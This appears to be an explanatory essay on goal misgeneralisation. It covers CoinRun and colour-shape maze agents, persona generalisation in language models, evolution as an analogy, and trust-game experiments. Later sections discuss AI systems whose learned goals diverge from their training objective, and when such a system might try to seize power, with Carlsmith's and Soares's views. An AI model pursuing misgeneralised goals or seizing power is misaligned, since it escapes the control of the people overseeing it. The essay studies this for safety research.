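Another experiment examined which wrong goal the CoinRun agent had learned. Every training level ended in a wall with the coin beside it, so the agent might have been heading for the wall instead of simply going right. The agent's network had an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates future reward to guide the actor's training. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference.

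Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic's value estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin had usually been. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right, whereas an actor that followed the critic would have stopped there or turned back. The critic had learned to value the wall instead of the coin, while the actor had simply learned to go right. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the two parts have different inductive biases. They add that an actor could fail in this way even if its critic had learned the true value of everything, so checking what a system's critic values would not show what the system will do.

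### Goals learned one after another

All these agents learned a single task from scratch. Developers usually train large AI systems in several stages, and people also acquire new goals on top of old ones. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied how an earlier goal affects a later one.

Their agents moved around mazes of 8 × 8 squares looking for an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Reaching it earned 1 point, and each step that didn't reach it lost 0.1 points. With three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring), there were 12 possible goals, and Brown and Young trained one agent on each. They then trained copies of each agent further, one on each of the eight red or black goals. This gave 96 two-stage agents, or 108 agents including the original 12. Each stage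 lasted 3 million steps, in mazes that contained only the current goal.

Each test maze contained two objects. Adding a new colour and two new shapes gave 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent faced every pair 100 times, and Brown and Young recorded which object the agent reached first, if it reached either.

There was no guarantee that the results would make sense, because training had never required an agent to choose between objects. Brown and Young therefore tested whether each agent's choices fitted a single ranking. They used Elo scores, the system that rates chess players. If *V* is an object's score, the model gives

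P(agent picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*V*_A − *V*_B)/400))

so an agent should pick an object with a 400-point lead about ten times out of eleven. They fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. Leaving out near-ties, the scores identified the preferred object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. That average covers nearly 300 agents, including some from a later part of the study. The agents had acquired fairly consistent preferences about objects they had never had to compare, which makes it more reasonable to speak of their goals.

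Shape generally influenced these agents more than colour, the opposite of the 89% result. Crosses had the most influence and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the least. An agent that had learned to find red crosses strongly preferred other crosses to other red things, but one that had learned to find red diamonds strongly preferred red things and had only a slight preference for diamonds. The salience of a feature thus seems to depend on the network, the pictures and the other features present, so we should not expect a general rule that colour outweighs shape or the reverse.

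Agents also kept preferences from earlier goals. One agent learned to find blue diamonds and then red crosses. After the second stage it valued crosses, but it still had strong preferences for blue objects and diamonds, although neither had been rewarded since the first stage. To check that this was general, Brown and Young compared agents whose first goal had a given feature with agents whose training differed only in lacking that feature. The feature scored much higher among the agents that had once pursued it.

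The old goals could also prevent new ones from forming. An agent trained first to find another red object and then red crosses came to value red even more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses. It could already reach the new goal by looking for something red, so it had little reason to learn about shape. The training records support this explanation, because agents usually did worse for a while when their goal changed, but some did not when the new goal had a feature they already pursued.

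The order of the stages mattered when two goals shared a feature. For example, the cross shape often had much less influence when it appeared in the second goal than when it appeared in the first. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

### A model of how old goals shape new ones

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Their method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the 4.8 million adjustable numbers in the agent's network with ten, and simulates how training would change those ten.

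The list, *w*, has one entry for each of the four colours and six shapes. An object's features are another list, φ, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 elsewhere. The model gives the object a value

*v* = φ · *Sw*

where *S* is a table of numbers, the *saliency matrix*. It determines how readily training changes the value of each feature, and how far training on one feature spills over to others. If an agent faces objects *a* and *b*, the model predicts

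P(agent reaches *a*) = exp(*v*_a) / (exp(*v*_a) + exp(*v*_b) + 1)

where the 1 stands for reaching neither, an outcome with a fixed value of 0.

To simulate a stage of training, the model adjusts *w* in small steps so as to increase

*J* = *p* + τ*h*(*p*)

Here *p* is the probability of reaching the goal when it is the only object, and *h*(*p*) is a measure of uncertainty that is highest when *p* is one half. The number τ sets how far the simulated agent falls short of perfect reliability. Some calculus gives the direction of each step:

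change in *w* ∝ (1 − τ*v*) *p* (1 − *p*) *S*ᵀφ

The first bracket reaches zero when *v* = 1/τ, so learning stops once the goal is worth that much. If training runs to that point, the result is

*w*_new = *w*_old + [(1/τ − *v*_old) / |*S*ᵀφ|²] *S*ᵀφ

where *v*_old is what the goal was already worth to the agent when the stage began. The second stage starts from the *w* that the first one produced.

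A simple case shows why this reproduces what the agents did. Suppose every feature is equally salient, nothing spills over, all values start at zero, and learning stops when the goal is worth 1. Each stage then divides the value still missing equally between the goal's colour and shape.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
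| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

After training on red diamonds, an agent already values a red cross at 0.5 because it is red. Training on red crosses then adds only the remaining 0.5, so red and cross gain 0.25 each. The cross ends with half the value it would have had without the earlier stage, while the diamond keeps all of its value. If the order of training is reversed, the results for the two shapes are swapped. If the first goal had been a blue diamond, a red cross would have started at 0, all four features would have ended at 0.5, and the order would not have mattered.

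Brown and Young acknowledge that this principle resembles one in psychology. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972 that an animal learns about a signal only to the extent that the signals present do not already predict the outcome. If an animal has learned that a light means food, and the light and a tone then appear together before food, it learns little about the tone. Psychologists call this *blocking*. If the light and the tone appear together from the start, the animal comes to respond mostly to the more noticeable one, which is called *overshadowing*. In Brown and Young's formula, the term 1/τ − *v*_old corresponds to the animal's surprise. They also mention a rival theory in which animals learn about a combination of signals as a whole, which does not fit their method of adding up separate features.

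The model represents overshadowing with *S*, the strength of each feature. Brown and Young fitted the model to all their data and estimated strengths of about 8.9 for the cross, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for the diamond and 1.6 for black. A feature's share of the missing value depends mostly on its strength, so training on a red cross mainly raises the value of crosses, while training on a red diamond raises the value of red more than that of diamonds. This matches the agents' choices.

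### How well the model predicts

For this part of the study, Brown and Young added 190 agents, some of which had trained with a *distractor*, a second object that earned nothing. The model used the same 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. To test it on new cases, the researchers fitted it to three quarters of the training histories and predicted the rest. In a harder test, they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training and used it to predict agents with two. The table gives the average error in predicting how often each outcome occurred, where zero is a perfect prediction.

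| Method of prediction | Error on unseen histories | Error on two-stage agents after fitting to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| The same, ignoring the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| The same, using only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal odds for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The method captures something general, because it could predict the result of two stages after seeing only single ones, and could predict agents trained with distractors after seeing only agents trained without them. But ignoring the order of the stages barely increased the error on unseen histories. An agent's preferences depend a good deal on its earlier goals, but only slightly on the order in which it learned them. Brown and Young concede this and suggest that their model may not yet describe the effects of order correctly.

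Another weakness is that Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had found that a new seed can change an agent's preference, so the result of any single comparison, such as red crosses against red diamonds, could be partly luck. The averages are more reliable, because Brown and Young argue that many of their training histories are nearly identical except that the colours or shapes are swapped, which gives some of the protection that repeated runs would.

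### From mazes to language models

Brown and Young used one type of network, one training method and one kind of task. Language models learn from vast amounts of text before they are trained to behave in a particular way, so new training has far more earlier learning to build on. They can also fit a set of training examples by taking on a whole character or period, which a maze agent that detects only colours and shapes could not do. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model trained to give 19th-century bird names began to behave as if it belonged to the 19th century in general.

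In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for a rule to predict such leaps. They trained each language model to show one of four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins or praising the user, always under a single *system prompt*, an instruction that comes before the user's message. The training examples therefore fitted both "always do this" and "do this when you see this prompt". Combining the four behaviours with 15 prompts and two base models gave 120 trained models.

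Before training, the researchers measured how far each prompt moved a model's internal state from its state under the default prompt, which brings out its usual helpful-assistant character. The greater this distance, the more the learned behaviour stayed confined to the prompt it was trained under, with a correlation of 0.72 in one base model and 0.59 in the other. Training under a prompt that left the model close to its usual character tended to change its behaviour under other prompts too. These behaviours are habits of speech and problem-solving, which may not amount to goals. But the training left open whether they should apply under other prompts, and the distance partly predicted whether they did.

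Earlier training mattered here too. Zhao and colleagues trained models on one behaviour under the default prompt, then on another under a different prompt. The second behaviour spread more widely than it would have without the first stage. In the maze agents, by contrast, an old goal had narrowed what they learned from a new one, so the effects Brown and Young found may not carry over to language models unchanged.

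Evidence on timing is also mixed. According to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models that read favourable material about AI early on remained better aligned than others after identical later training. *Similar Models Learn Differently*, by Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), found that what a model read last mattered. The researchers gave copies of a partly trained model with a billion parameters different final batches of text, followed by identical instruction training. A copy that had read about safety and one that had read ordinary web pages then refused harmful requests about equally often. But when both went through the same further training, the web copy's refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points and the safety copy's by only 24.0. The safety text had this effect only if it came at the end, and the effect nearly vanished when the final batch was a tiny fraction of all the model had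 read.

The two copies had looked interchangeable before the further training, so their behaviour at that point was a poor guide to how they would change. Forecasts by language models are not much better. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), Claude, Anthropic's language model, was asked to predict how training a model in one trait would alter its others. Its predictions correlated only weakly with what happened, at about 0.21 to 0.35. A smaller model, asked to predict the effects of such training on itself, also did poorly. In the mazes, the values that Brown and Young's model assigned to objects had a correlation of 0.79 with the agents' own scores, but they had fitted the model to those same data, and the world had only ten features.

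### What mazes can tell us about childhood

Some researchers compare training an AI system to raising a child. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) argues that developers should build values into a model's training text from the start, because the stage at which they usually add them may be too late for the values to become deeply embedded. The paper is a proposal and offers no evidence about children. It also fits poorly with the finding that protective text had to come last.

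In Brown and Young's maze experiments, the first goal an agent learned had a lasting effect, even though both training stages had the same length and learning rule. The agents had no early period of special openness, which is a common explanation for why childhood values last. Children may still have such a period, but the persistence of their early values is weak evidence for it.

We cannot infer from these experiments how long an early value lasts in a person. Brown and Young suggest that much longer training might weaken the influence of an agent's first goals, and childhood lasts years. Children also remember particular events, ask for reasons and choose some of their own experiences, which these agents could not do.

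Most of the two-stage agents also had no reason to give up what they had learned first. An agent that moved from blue diamonds to red crosses met no blue diamonds in the second stage, so its preference for them never lowered its score. Similarly, a girl who grows up by the sea and then moves to the mountains may become a keen climber and still love the sea all her life, because nothing in the mountains discourages it. But Brown and Young's equations predict that if a distractor shares features with the old goal and draws the agent off course, training lowers the value of those features.

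## Evolved human drives outside the environment that shaped them

People have some likes and dislikes that nobody taught them. Babies enjoy sweet tastes from birth, and most adolescents come to want sex whether or not anyone encourages them. These drives evolved through natural selection, and writers on AI have long used them to illustrate how a goal can go wrong when the environment changes.

We can describe human evolution as a training run, with natural selection as the trainer, our ancestors' lives as the training distribution, and inclusive genetic fitness as the reference objective. Selection works through differences in reproduction. Suppose carriers of one gene variant leave four surviving offspring each and carriers of another leave three. If the variants start out equally common, the first will outnumber the second by (4/3)⁷, or about 7.5 to 1, after seven generations. The animals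 don't need to know anything about fitness. A variant spreads if it makes its carriers eat, mate or look after their young in ways that leave more descendants, and the resulting drives are proxy goals.

| Proxy goal | What it tended to bring our ancestors | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Sweet food | Energy, from ripe fruit and honey | Artificial sweeteners supply the taste without the energy, and sugar is cheap even for people who have plenty to eat |
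| Sex | Children | Contraception prevents pregnancy |
| Status | Allies, food and mates | People can spend the years in which they might have had children on winning status at work |

### Sweetness, sex and status

Of the three drives, the sex drive illustrates the problem best, because contraception lets people satisfy it while preventing the reproduction that made selection favour it. Artificial sweeteners clearly separate sweetness from energy, but a sweet tooth may not reduce how many descendants people now have, since the damage to health often comes after they have had their children. The drive for status is also a doubtful example, because some people still use their status to have large families.

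Birth rates are consistent with this. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* put global fertility at about 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990. More than half of all countries were below 2.1, roughly the level at which a population replaces itself. Many people in those countries could raise more children than they have.

A desire for sex was never enough to leave descendants, because babies die without care. Selection also favoured the desire to have children and care for them, and contraception doesn't remove that desire. People limited their families long before modern contraception, sometimes by neglect or infanticide. According to David Lancy's *The Anthropology of Childhood*, foragers, for whom children are a burden, have smaller families than farmers, for whom children are useful workers. So a couple who stop at two children may be weighing them against other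 things much as their ancestors did.

Even so, few people aim at fitness itself. Nate Soares tests this with thought experiments in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*. If someone offered to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that served your fitness more efficiently, most of us would refuse. If your children could move to silicon bodies and leave their genomes behind, you would probably still love them, even though they would have lost almost everything that matters for genetic fitness.

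This agrees with a change that psychologists made. A reader of Soares's essay recalls that earlier researchers often modelled animals as if they maximised fitness, though few took this literally. In the late 1980s, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby replaced that model with one of many specialised adaptations, each responding to something that had usually accompanied fitness, such as food, mates or kin. *Evolutionary mismatch* occurs when such an adaptation fails in an environment unlike the one in which it evolved.

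Mismatch counts as goal misgeneralisation only if people keep their skills, and they clearly do, since making the contraceptive pill took excellent chemistry. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be able to achieve the intended goal, and many people can. A healthy man who wanted as many genetic descendants as possible could donate sperm at every opportunity, but men are rarely very interested in doing so, as one participant observes in the online dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*

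### Generosity to strangers

A drive can also misfire in dealings with other people. Experimenters study generosity with *one-shot games*, in which people interact once with a stranger who cannot repay or punish them. In a common version, one player receives some money and decides how much to give to an anonymous second player, and many people give something.

Terence Burnham and Dominic Johnson argue in *The Biological and Evolutionary Logic of Human Cooperation* (2005) that generosity to strangers is maladaptive and that ordinary selection on individuals produced it. Our ancestors lived in small groups, where someone who shared food would probably meet the recipient again and others would hear about it. The reference objective is the giver's own fitness, and the proxy goal is to be generous to anyone the giver deals with. The environment shifted from a band of familiar people to a laboratory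 or a city full of strangers.

Delton, Krasnow, Cosmides and Tooby offer a rival explanation in *Evolution of Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Can Explain Human Generosity in One-Shot Encounters* (2011). They simulated populations of agents that had to decide whether to cooperate without knowing whether they would meet the same partner again. An agent that mistakes a one-off encounter for a lasting relationship risks wasting one act of help, but an agent that makes the opposite mistake loses all the benefits of the relationship, which may be far greater. Selection therefore produced agents that cooperated even when they had reason to think they would never meet their partner again.

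A simple version of the comparison shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose helping costs the helper *c* and gives the other player *b*. The partner helps in the first round and then keeps helping for as long as the agent does. Lasting relationships run for *n* rounds on average, and *q* is the probability that this encounter is the start of one. By helping instead of refusing, the agent loses *c* in the first round whatever happens. If the relationship is a lasting one, it also gains *n* − 1 further rounds of mutual help, each worth *b* − *c*. So helping pays if

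*q*(*n* − 1)(*b* − *c*) > *c*

With *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and *n* = 10, this becomes 18*q* > 1. The agent should help a stranger whenever the chance of a lasting relationship is greater than 1 in 18, or about 5.6%.

Now suppose half of all encounters are one-off, and that a foreign accent, for example, accompanies 90% of those but only 10% of lasting relationships. An agent that hears the accent should put the chance of a lasting relationship at 10%, which is still high enough to make helping worthwhile. But if only half of all partners return help, the threshold for helping doubles to 1 in 9, and the agent should refuse.

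On this account, one-off encounters belong to the training distribution, and generosity in them is an occasional loss from following a good rule. The payoff-maximiser likewise cooperated on its first move because it could not tell lasting partners from passing defectors. Burnham and Johnson's account, by contrast, depends on our ancestors' world having differed from ours in how much it rewarded generosity to the people they met.

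Laboratory experiments complicate this contrast. An experimenter who promises that the players will never meet again seems to set *q* to zero, and a player who fully believed the promise and cared only about her own payoff would keep the money. Defenders of the rival model can answer that nobody could have given our ancestors such a guarantee, so people did not evolve to respond to one. But then certainty is out of distribution, and the rival model also explains laboratory generosity partly by a mismatch. The remaining disagreement is about whether our ancestors often met people they would never see again, which is hard to establish now. Neither account rules out that the players also learned to be generous during their own lives.

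### Who trained the person who likes ice cream?

Yudkowsky has used ice cream to make the argument from evolution. Our ancestors evolved to want foods like honey and cooked gazelle, but ice cream suits the taste buds we inherited from them better than anything in the environment where those taste buds evolved. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that the example confuses two different learning processes.

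According to Pope, human ancestors who ate foods high in sugar, fat and salt tended to reproduce more, so selection favoured brains with reward circuits that respond to such foods. Modern people inherit those circuits, which respond when they eat ice cream and make them more inclined to eat it again. Food companies have an incentive to sell whatever has this effect.

So evolution gave her a way of learning, and she learned the liking herself. She never lived among gazelle hunters, so their lives were not part of her training. Comparing her with a hunter compares two learners who trained in different environments, whereas goal misgeneralisation concerns one learner that trains in one environment and then acts in another.

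The disagreement becomes clearer if we assign the roles in both ways:

| | Selection as the trainer | Reward circuits as the trainer |
|---|---|---|
| What learns | A lineage, over many generations | One person, over one life |
| Training distribution | Ancestral environments | Everything that happens to her, including ice cream |
| Eating ice cream is | Out of distribution | Something her training rewarded |

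If we use the right-hand column but still judge the outcome by genetic fitness, ice cream becomes a case of reward misspecification, because the circuits reward sugar and fat whether or not these help her leave descendants. Misgeneralisation within one life would be more like a child learning from ice lollies that cold things are nice to lick, then applying that lesson to a frozen lamp post, which her training did not cover.

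Pope also argues that people did not come to value fitness itself because ancestral humans had no concept of inclusive genetic fitness, so selection could never favour circuits that made people value it. He compares evolution's influence over our values to trying to land a plane at a particular airport without knowing where it is, while controlling only the shape of the plane's fuselage at take-off. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he adds that whatever the animals of one generation learn is lost when they die, and only a slight change in the balance of inherited traits reaches the next generation. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, adjusts the AI's own cognition directly and keeps the result.

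Pope therefore advises AI developers not to reward their systems for bad actions. He admits that this may be hard, because developers often use learned reward functions and do not know exactly what those functions reward.

That admission gives his critics an argument. Among the foods available to our ancestors, a circuit that rewarded "nourishing food" would have responded in much the same way as one that rewarded "sugar, fat and salt", so selection could not favour one over the other. The difference appeared with foods like ice cream. The underdetermination therefore remains, but in the reward circuits instead of the person's learned preferences. Developers may face the same difficulty if an AI system keeps learning after release, because they will have chosen the mechanism that gives rewards but will not be able to check each one.

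In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues more generally that even if we can fully explain one development in human history, it does not follow that we should never cite evolution as evidence about AI. By that standard, we would have to discard most arguments that reason from one class of cases to another. A commenter on the reply defends Pope by recalling his example of an imaginary car company that uses landmines as hubcaps. Other car makers can learn nothing from the company's disasters if its reasons for using landmines do not apply to them, however similar the businesses look from outside.

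I think Pope is right about the ice cream. Our taste for it shows a learner coming to value what its reward circuits rewarded, which is not evidence that a trained system will change its aims when it leaves training. However, his argument mostly moves the failure back to evolution, which produced those circuits and could not distinguish a good reward from a merely convenient one.

### How much do genes fix?

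Pope's objection is part of a wider view called *shard theory*, which he developed with Alex Turner. According to this view, genes supply fairly crude reward circuits, and people learn their values on top of these, mostly in brain regions that start out close to random. For example, the genome cannot make people fear death by wiring fear to the concept of death, because each brain learns that concept and its location in the brain is not fixed in advance.

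Critics from behaviour genetics reply that this leaves too little for genes to do. Their main evidence is *heritability*, the share of the variation in a trait within a population that goes with genetic differences:

heritability = genetic variance / total variance

Researchers often estimate heritability by comparing identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. In the simplest method, heritability is twice the difference between the identical twins' correlation on a trait and the fraternal twins' correlation. If identical twins correlate at 0.5 on some measure of religious feeling and fraternal twins at 0.3, heritability is 2 × (0.5 − 0.3), or 0.4. Shared upbringing accounts for another 0.1 of the variation, and the remaining 0.5 comes from individual experience and measurement error.

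*Meta-Analysis of the Heritability of Human Traits Based on Fifty Years of Twin Studies* (Polderman et al., 2015) combined 2,748 publications covering 17,804 traits and found an average heritability of 0.49. Political, religious and moral attitudes are also moderately heritable, and shared upbringing often explains less than one might expect. The critics add that some genetic influences appear late. The heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood, which is hard to reconcile with the view that genes set up a few circuits before birth and experience determines the rest.

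Heritability concerns only differences between people, so a heritability of 0.4 does not mean that genes determine 40% of anybody's religious feeling. The figure may also change in another population or period. If everyone liked sweetness equally because of their genes, the heritability of that liking would be undefined, because there would be no variation to explain.

A heritable value can still be learned. Suppose one of two sisters inherits a stronger response to sugar. Both eat the same desserts, but only she grows up to love them. A twin study would attribute part of the difference to genes, and Pope could still say that she learned to love desserts through reward. The evidence counts against the claim that genes contribute only a few crude circuits that are alike in everyone, but it leaves a large role for lifetime learning.

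If genes can shape values as closely as the critique suggests, selection had more control over what people want, and Pope's comparison with the plane is less apt. People's indifference to fitness would then be somewhat better evidence that a trainer can fail to instil its objective. Pope's point about the missing concept would still hold, because even full control over values cannot instil a goal that the learner cannot represent.

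### Did evolution succeed after all?

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell rejects the claim that evolution failed to align humans. He measures success by the number of copies of the genes that define a species, and by that measure humans have done more than four orders of magnitude better than a typical great ape. He argues that if intelligence usually led a species to stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations that died out this way, but we have found none.

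Critics answered that selection does not favour genes for making a species numerous. It favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, and the two can come apart. One commenter's example is a gene that helps its carriers but harms everyone in the species a little with each additional copy. Suppose that when a share *x* of the population carries it,

offspring per carrier = 1.2 − 0.3*x*

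offspring per non-carrier = 1.1 − 0.3*x*

Carriers always leave 0.1 more offspring than non-carriers, so selection keeps favouring the gene even when the population ends up shrinking. The population grows while the gene is rare, but once everyone has it, each individual leaves only 0.9 offspring and numbers fall by a tenth every generation.

Cannell replies that selection also acts on groups and species, which tends to remove such genes in the long run, and that humans score well on any reasonable definition. His opponent in the dialogue doubts that selection between species contributed much to human design. He also regards our large population as a by-product of technology, which people developed for their own reasons. It made them more powerful, and for a time this has meant more copies of their DNA. To find out what people want, we should look at what they do when they no longer need children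 or a large population to get it.

The two also disagree about whether to look at the species or the individual. Cannell accepts that individuals vary greatly, from people with no interest in descendants to men who go to extraordinary lengths to donate sperm. He thinks the species is the right unit, because a large population can serve fitness well on average even if most of its members do not. His opponent wants to know what the individual optimiser is trying to do, because that will determine what happens once it has the power to get its way. By the end of the exchange, the opponent has come to think it makes little sense to call humans "misaligned with evolution", because evolution does not plan and has no utility function. But he still holds his main point, that a process can select very hard for one thing and produce an agent that pursues another.

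Both sides agree on the population figures, so the figures cannot settle the dispute. *Evolution has succeeded at aligning homo sapiens brains to date* identifies the open question, which is whether our drives promote fitness only in environments similar enough to the ancestral one. So far, they have promoted it well enough to produce billions of people. But much of that growth came from keeping children alive, and falling birth rates suggest that the drives may do less for fitness as people gain more control over their lives. Selection may eventually correct this by favouring people who want larger families, although culture and technology now change much faster than genes do.

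### What each side infers about AI

If Cannell is right, a large population of AI systems might serve human interests overall even if many individual systems were flawed. He concedes that the comparison no longer holds if a single system takes over. He likens that case to giving one medieval person magical power over the world, and he estimates a 50% to 90% chance that the result would still score reasonably well on genetic fitness. A reader of the dialogue objects that the argument is somewhat circular, because humans count as a lasting success only if AI does not destroy them.

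Soares is much more pessimistic. People care about their children, which is close to caring about fitness, but the two diverge once people have enough options. An AI that cared about goodness only in the way we care about fitness might likewise find ways to satisfy its other goals that left little of what we value. He also doubts that developers could rely on AI systems becoming kind the way humans did, by having to get along with others.

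Elsewhere he gives several reasons for this scepticism. Kindness helped our ancestors form alliances, but an agent can get the same benefit from a reputation for honesty or from motives that others can easily read. Human kindness also has many particular features, such as how long our patience lasts and which kinds of cheating anger us, and a different history could have produced different ones. Empathy may depend on people understanding others with the same mental machinery they use to understand themselves, and an AI might not work that way. Finally, an agent that reflects on its own motives might decide that kindness was only a means and replace it with something more efficient.

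The model of generosity illustrates the first of these reasons. The condition *q*(*n* − 1)(*b* − *c*) > *c* has no term for caring about anyone. An agent that could estimate *q* accurately would do better than a kind one by cooperating with lasting partners and exploiting the rest. Kindness may have worked well for creatures that estimated *q* poorly. But this shows only that selection could have produced cooperation without kindness, and developers can reward kindness directly in situations where it would not otherwise benefit the agent.

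Pope expects AI systems to resemble us more than Soares expects them to. He argues that brains and current AI systems learn in similar ways, mostly by predicting what comes next and to a lesser extent through reinforcement. Most AI training data also comes from people. He therefore thinks learning within a human lifetime is a better guide to AI than evolution is. He put the chance of AI causing doom at around 5%.

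Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote on the subject shortly before joining Anthropic, takes a position between them. He accepts Pope's point that humans evolved without a concept of fitness, but adds that AI systems learn what "honesty" and "harmlessness" mean early in training. Training can then reinforce honesty, although understanding the concept does not by itself make a system honest. He still thinks the motives of AI systems may well turn out to be strange.

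Carlsmith's main disagreement with Soares is about whether strange motives would be fatal. If we let an AI reshape the world in pursuit of its own long-term goals, even a small error in those goals might ruin the result. Carlsmith proposes a less demanding aim, an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power. Such an AI would need motives that concern its actions directly. For example, an agent with a strict rule against lying refuses to lie now, even to prevent five lies later. It doesn't need to share our vision of the future or understand lying exactly as we do, as long as it refuses in the dangerous situations it actually meets. Similarly, image classifiers can be reliable enough to use even though they make some mistakes no human would.

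Whether this works depends on how much the AI could gain by disobeying and how easily it could succeed. Carlsmith argues that an AI that wants power may still not try to take it if it dislikes the available ways of getting it or fears the consequences of failure. As he reads Yudkowsky and Soares, they assume an AI so capable that taking over would have almost no downside for it, and that even a slight desire for power would therefore be enough to make it try. He thinks this assumption is less likely to hold for the moderately capable systems that could help researchers make later ones safe.

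Carlsmith does not claim that the approach is secure. An AI that will not lie may find a way to seize power without lying, and a list of prohibitions helps less when there are more ways to seize power. Strange motives would also make it harder to predict what an AI will do in unfamiliar situations, the difficulty that the evolutionary analogy was meant to illustrate. He considers it extremely dangerous to depend on such motives in systems smarter than people, and he wants developers to stop doing so as soon as they can.

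The most radical response is to abandon the analogy. *The evolution argument sucks* (2026) accepts evolution as evidence that a process selecting for some criterion can produce an agent whose goals differ from it, but denies that evolution can tell us how often this will happen in AI systems. The genome can specify only how a brain will develop and learn, so selection's failure to instil an abstract goal resembles that of a developer who could choose a network's design but none of its training data. Broad comparisons may have been reasonable in 2005, when there was little else to go on, but researchers can now train AI systems and observe how they generalise. A commenter replies that evolution was only one example of the more general point that good performance in training does not reveal how a system achieves it. The coin and maze experiments support that point without relying on the analogy.

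## People who learned to cooperate and then met strangers or cheats

A person who keeps cooperating among cheats may be acting on a value she learned in her old setting, or only on an outdated expectation that others will cooperate. If the reference objective is the trader's income, her goal has misgeneralised only in the first case. Her first few deals at the port are not enough to tell the two cases apart, because she would cooperate in both.

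### Telling a value from an expectation

Economists often study trust with a *trust game*. One player, the trustor, has 50 units of money and can keep them or send them to a second player, the trustee. The experimenter triples any money sent, and the trustee then decides how much of the 150 units to return. Suppose the trustor expects to get back *r* units, and that a unit in the trustee's pocket is worth *a* times as much to her as a unit in her own. She does better by her own lights if she sends the money when

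*r* + *a*(150 − *r*) > 50

A trustor who expects 60 units back should send the money even if she cares nothing for the trustee (*a* = 0). One who expects only 20 back should send it if *a* is more than 30/130, or about 0.23. An experimenter who sees both send the money cannot tell which one expected a profit and which one cared about the trustee.

In the *dictator game*, a player decides once how much money to give an anonymous stranger, and she can expect nothing in return. A player who cares only about her own payoff will keep everything, but one who wants to be kind to anyone who has not cheated her has a reason to give. The game is therefore a distinguishing situation for these two goals, which looked alike in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

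Giving can still depend on beliefs. The player may want to be generous only to people she thinks would have been generous in her place. She may also suspect that the experimenter will find out what she gave. An experimenter also can't tell from one gift where her generosity came from. Finding out requires randomly assigning people to different training and seeing whether their gifts differ.

An experimenter can also correct people's expectations directly, for example by telling trustors from an honest town and a dishonest one that 70% of trustees return nothing and the rest return 75 units. Anyone who believes this should expect 22.5 units back on average. If people from the honest town still send money more often, the reason cannot be that they expect more back. They probably put more weight on the trustee's gain, unless they enjoy gambling more.

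People who move get the same information more slowly, through experience. An outdated expectation should fade as they learn how others behave in the new place, whereas a value may last. But moving also brings new friends and new penalties, which may change a person's values too. Conduct that persists after a mover has learned the facts is therefore evidence of a value, but conduct that fades is weaker evidence of a mere expectation, because the person's values may have changed.

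### Twenty minutes of training

In *Habits of Virtue* (2016), Peysakhovich and Rand ran a laboratory experiment that closely resembled the trader's move. They put some people in a high-trust setting, where most partners cooperate and cheats are rare or face punishment, and others in a high-conflict setting, where partners often cheat, exploit or attack. Everyone then played one-shot games with anonymous partners.

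The first experiment had 96 participants, with an average age of about 22, in six sessions at Harvard. Participants trained by playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a series of partners. Three sessions used one kind of training and three used the other.

| | High-trust training | High-conflict training |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4 units each | 4 units each |
| Both defect | 1 unit each | 1 unit each |
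| Only one defects | 5 for the defector, 0 for the other | 6 for the defector, 0 for the other |
| Chance of another round | 7/8 | 1/8 |
| Average length of a game | 8 rounds | 1.14 rounds |
| Amount of play | 53 rounds in 10 games | 51 rounds in 45 games |

In the high-trust games, a player who defected against a cooperative partner gained 1 unit at once but lost 21 on average if the partner then defected for the rest of the game. In the high-conflict games, defecting gained 2 units, and on average only a seventh of a round remained in which the partner could retaliate. The expected loss from retaliation was only 3/7 of a unit, so no threat of it could make cooperating more profitable than defecting.

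Participants cooperated in about 71% of decisions in the high-trust games and 15% in the high-conflict games. Because cooperators earned more, Peysakhovich and Rand gave the high-conflict players a larger sum to start with, and they finished the training slightly richer than the high-trust players. Wealth therefore cannot explain any greater generosity in the high-trust group.

The one-shot games that followed included the trust game, the dictator game, a *public goods game* and an *ultimatum game*. In the public goods game, four players each decide how many of their 100 units to put in a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally, so each player gets back only 0.4 of every unit they contribute. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 100 units and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing.

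| Decision | After high-trust training | After high-conflict training |
|---|---|---|
| Share a dictator gave away | 22.7% | 9.5% |
| Share a trustee returned | 33.7% | 22.1% |
| Share contributed to the common pot | 39.5% | 26.2% |
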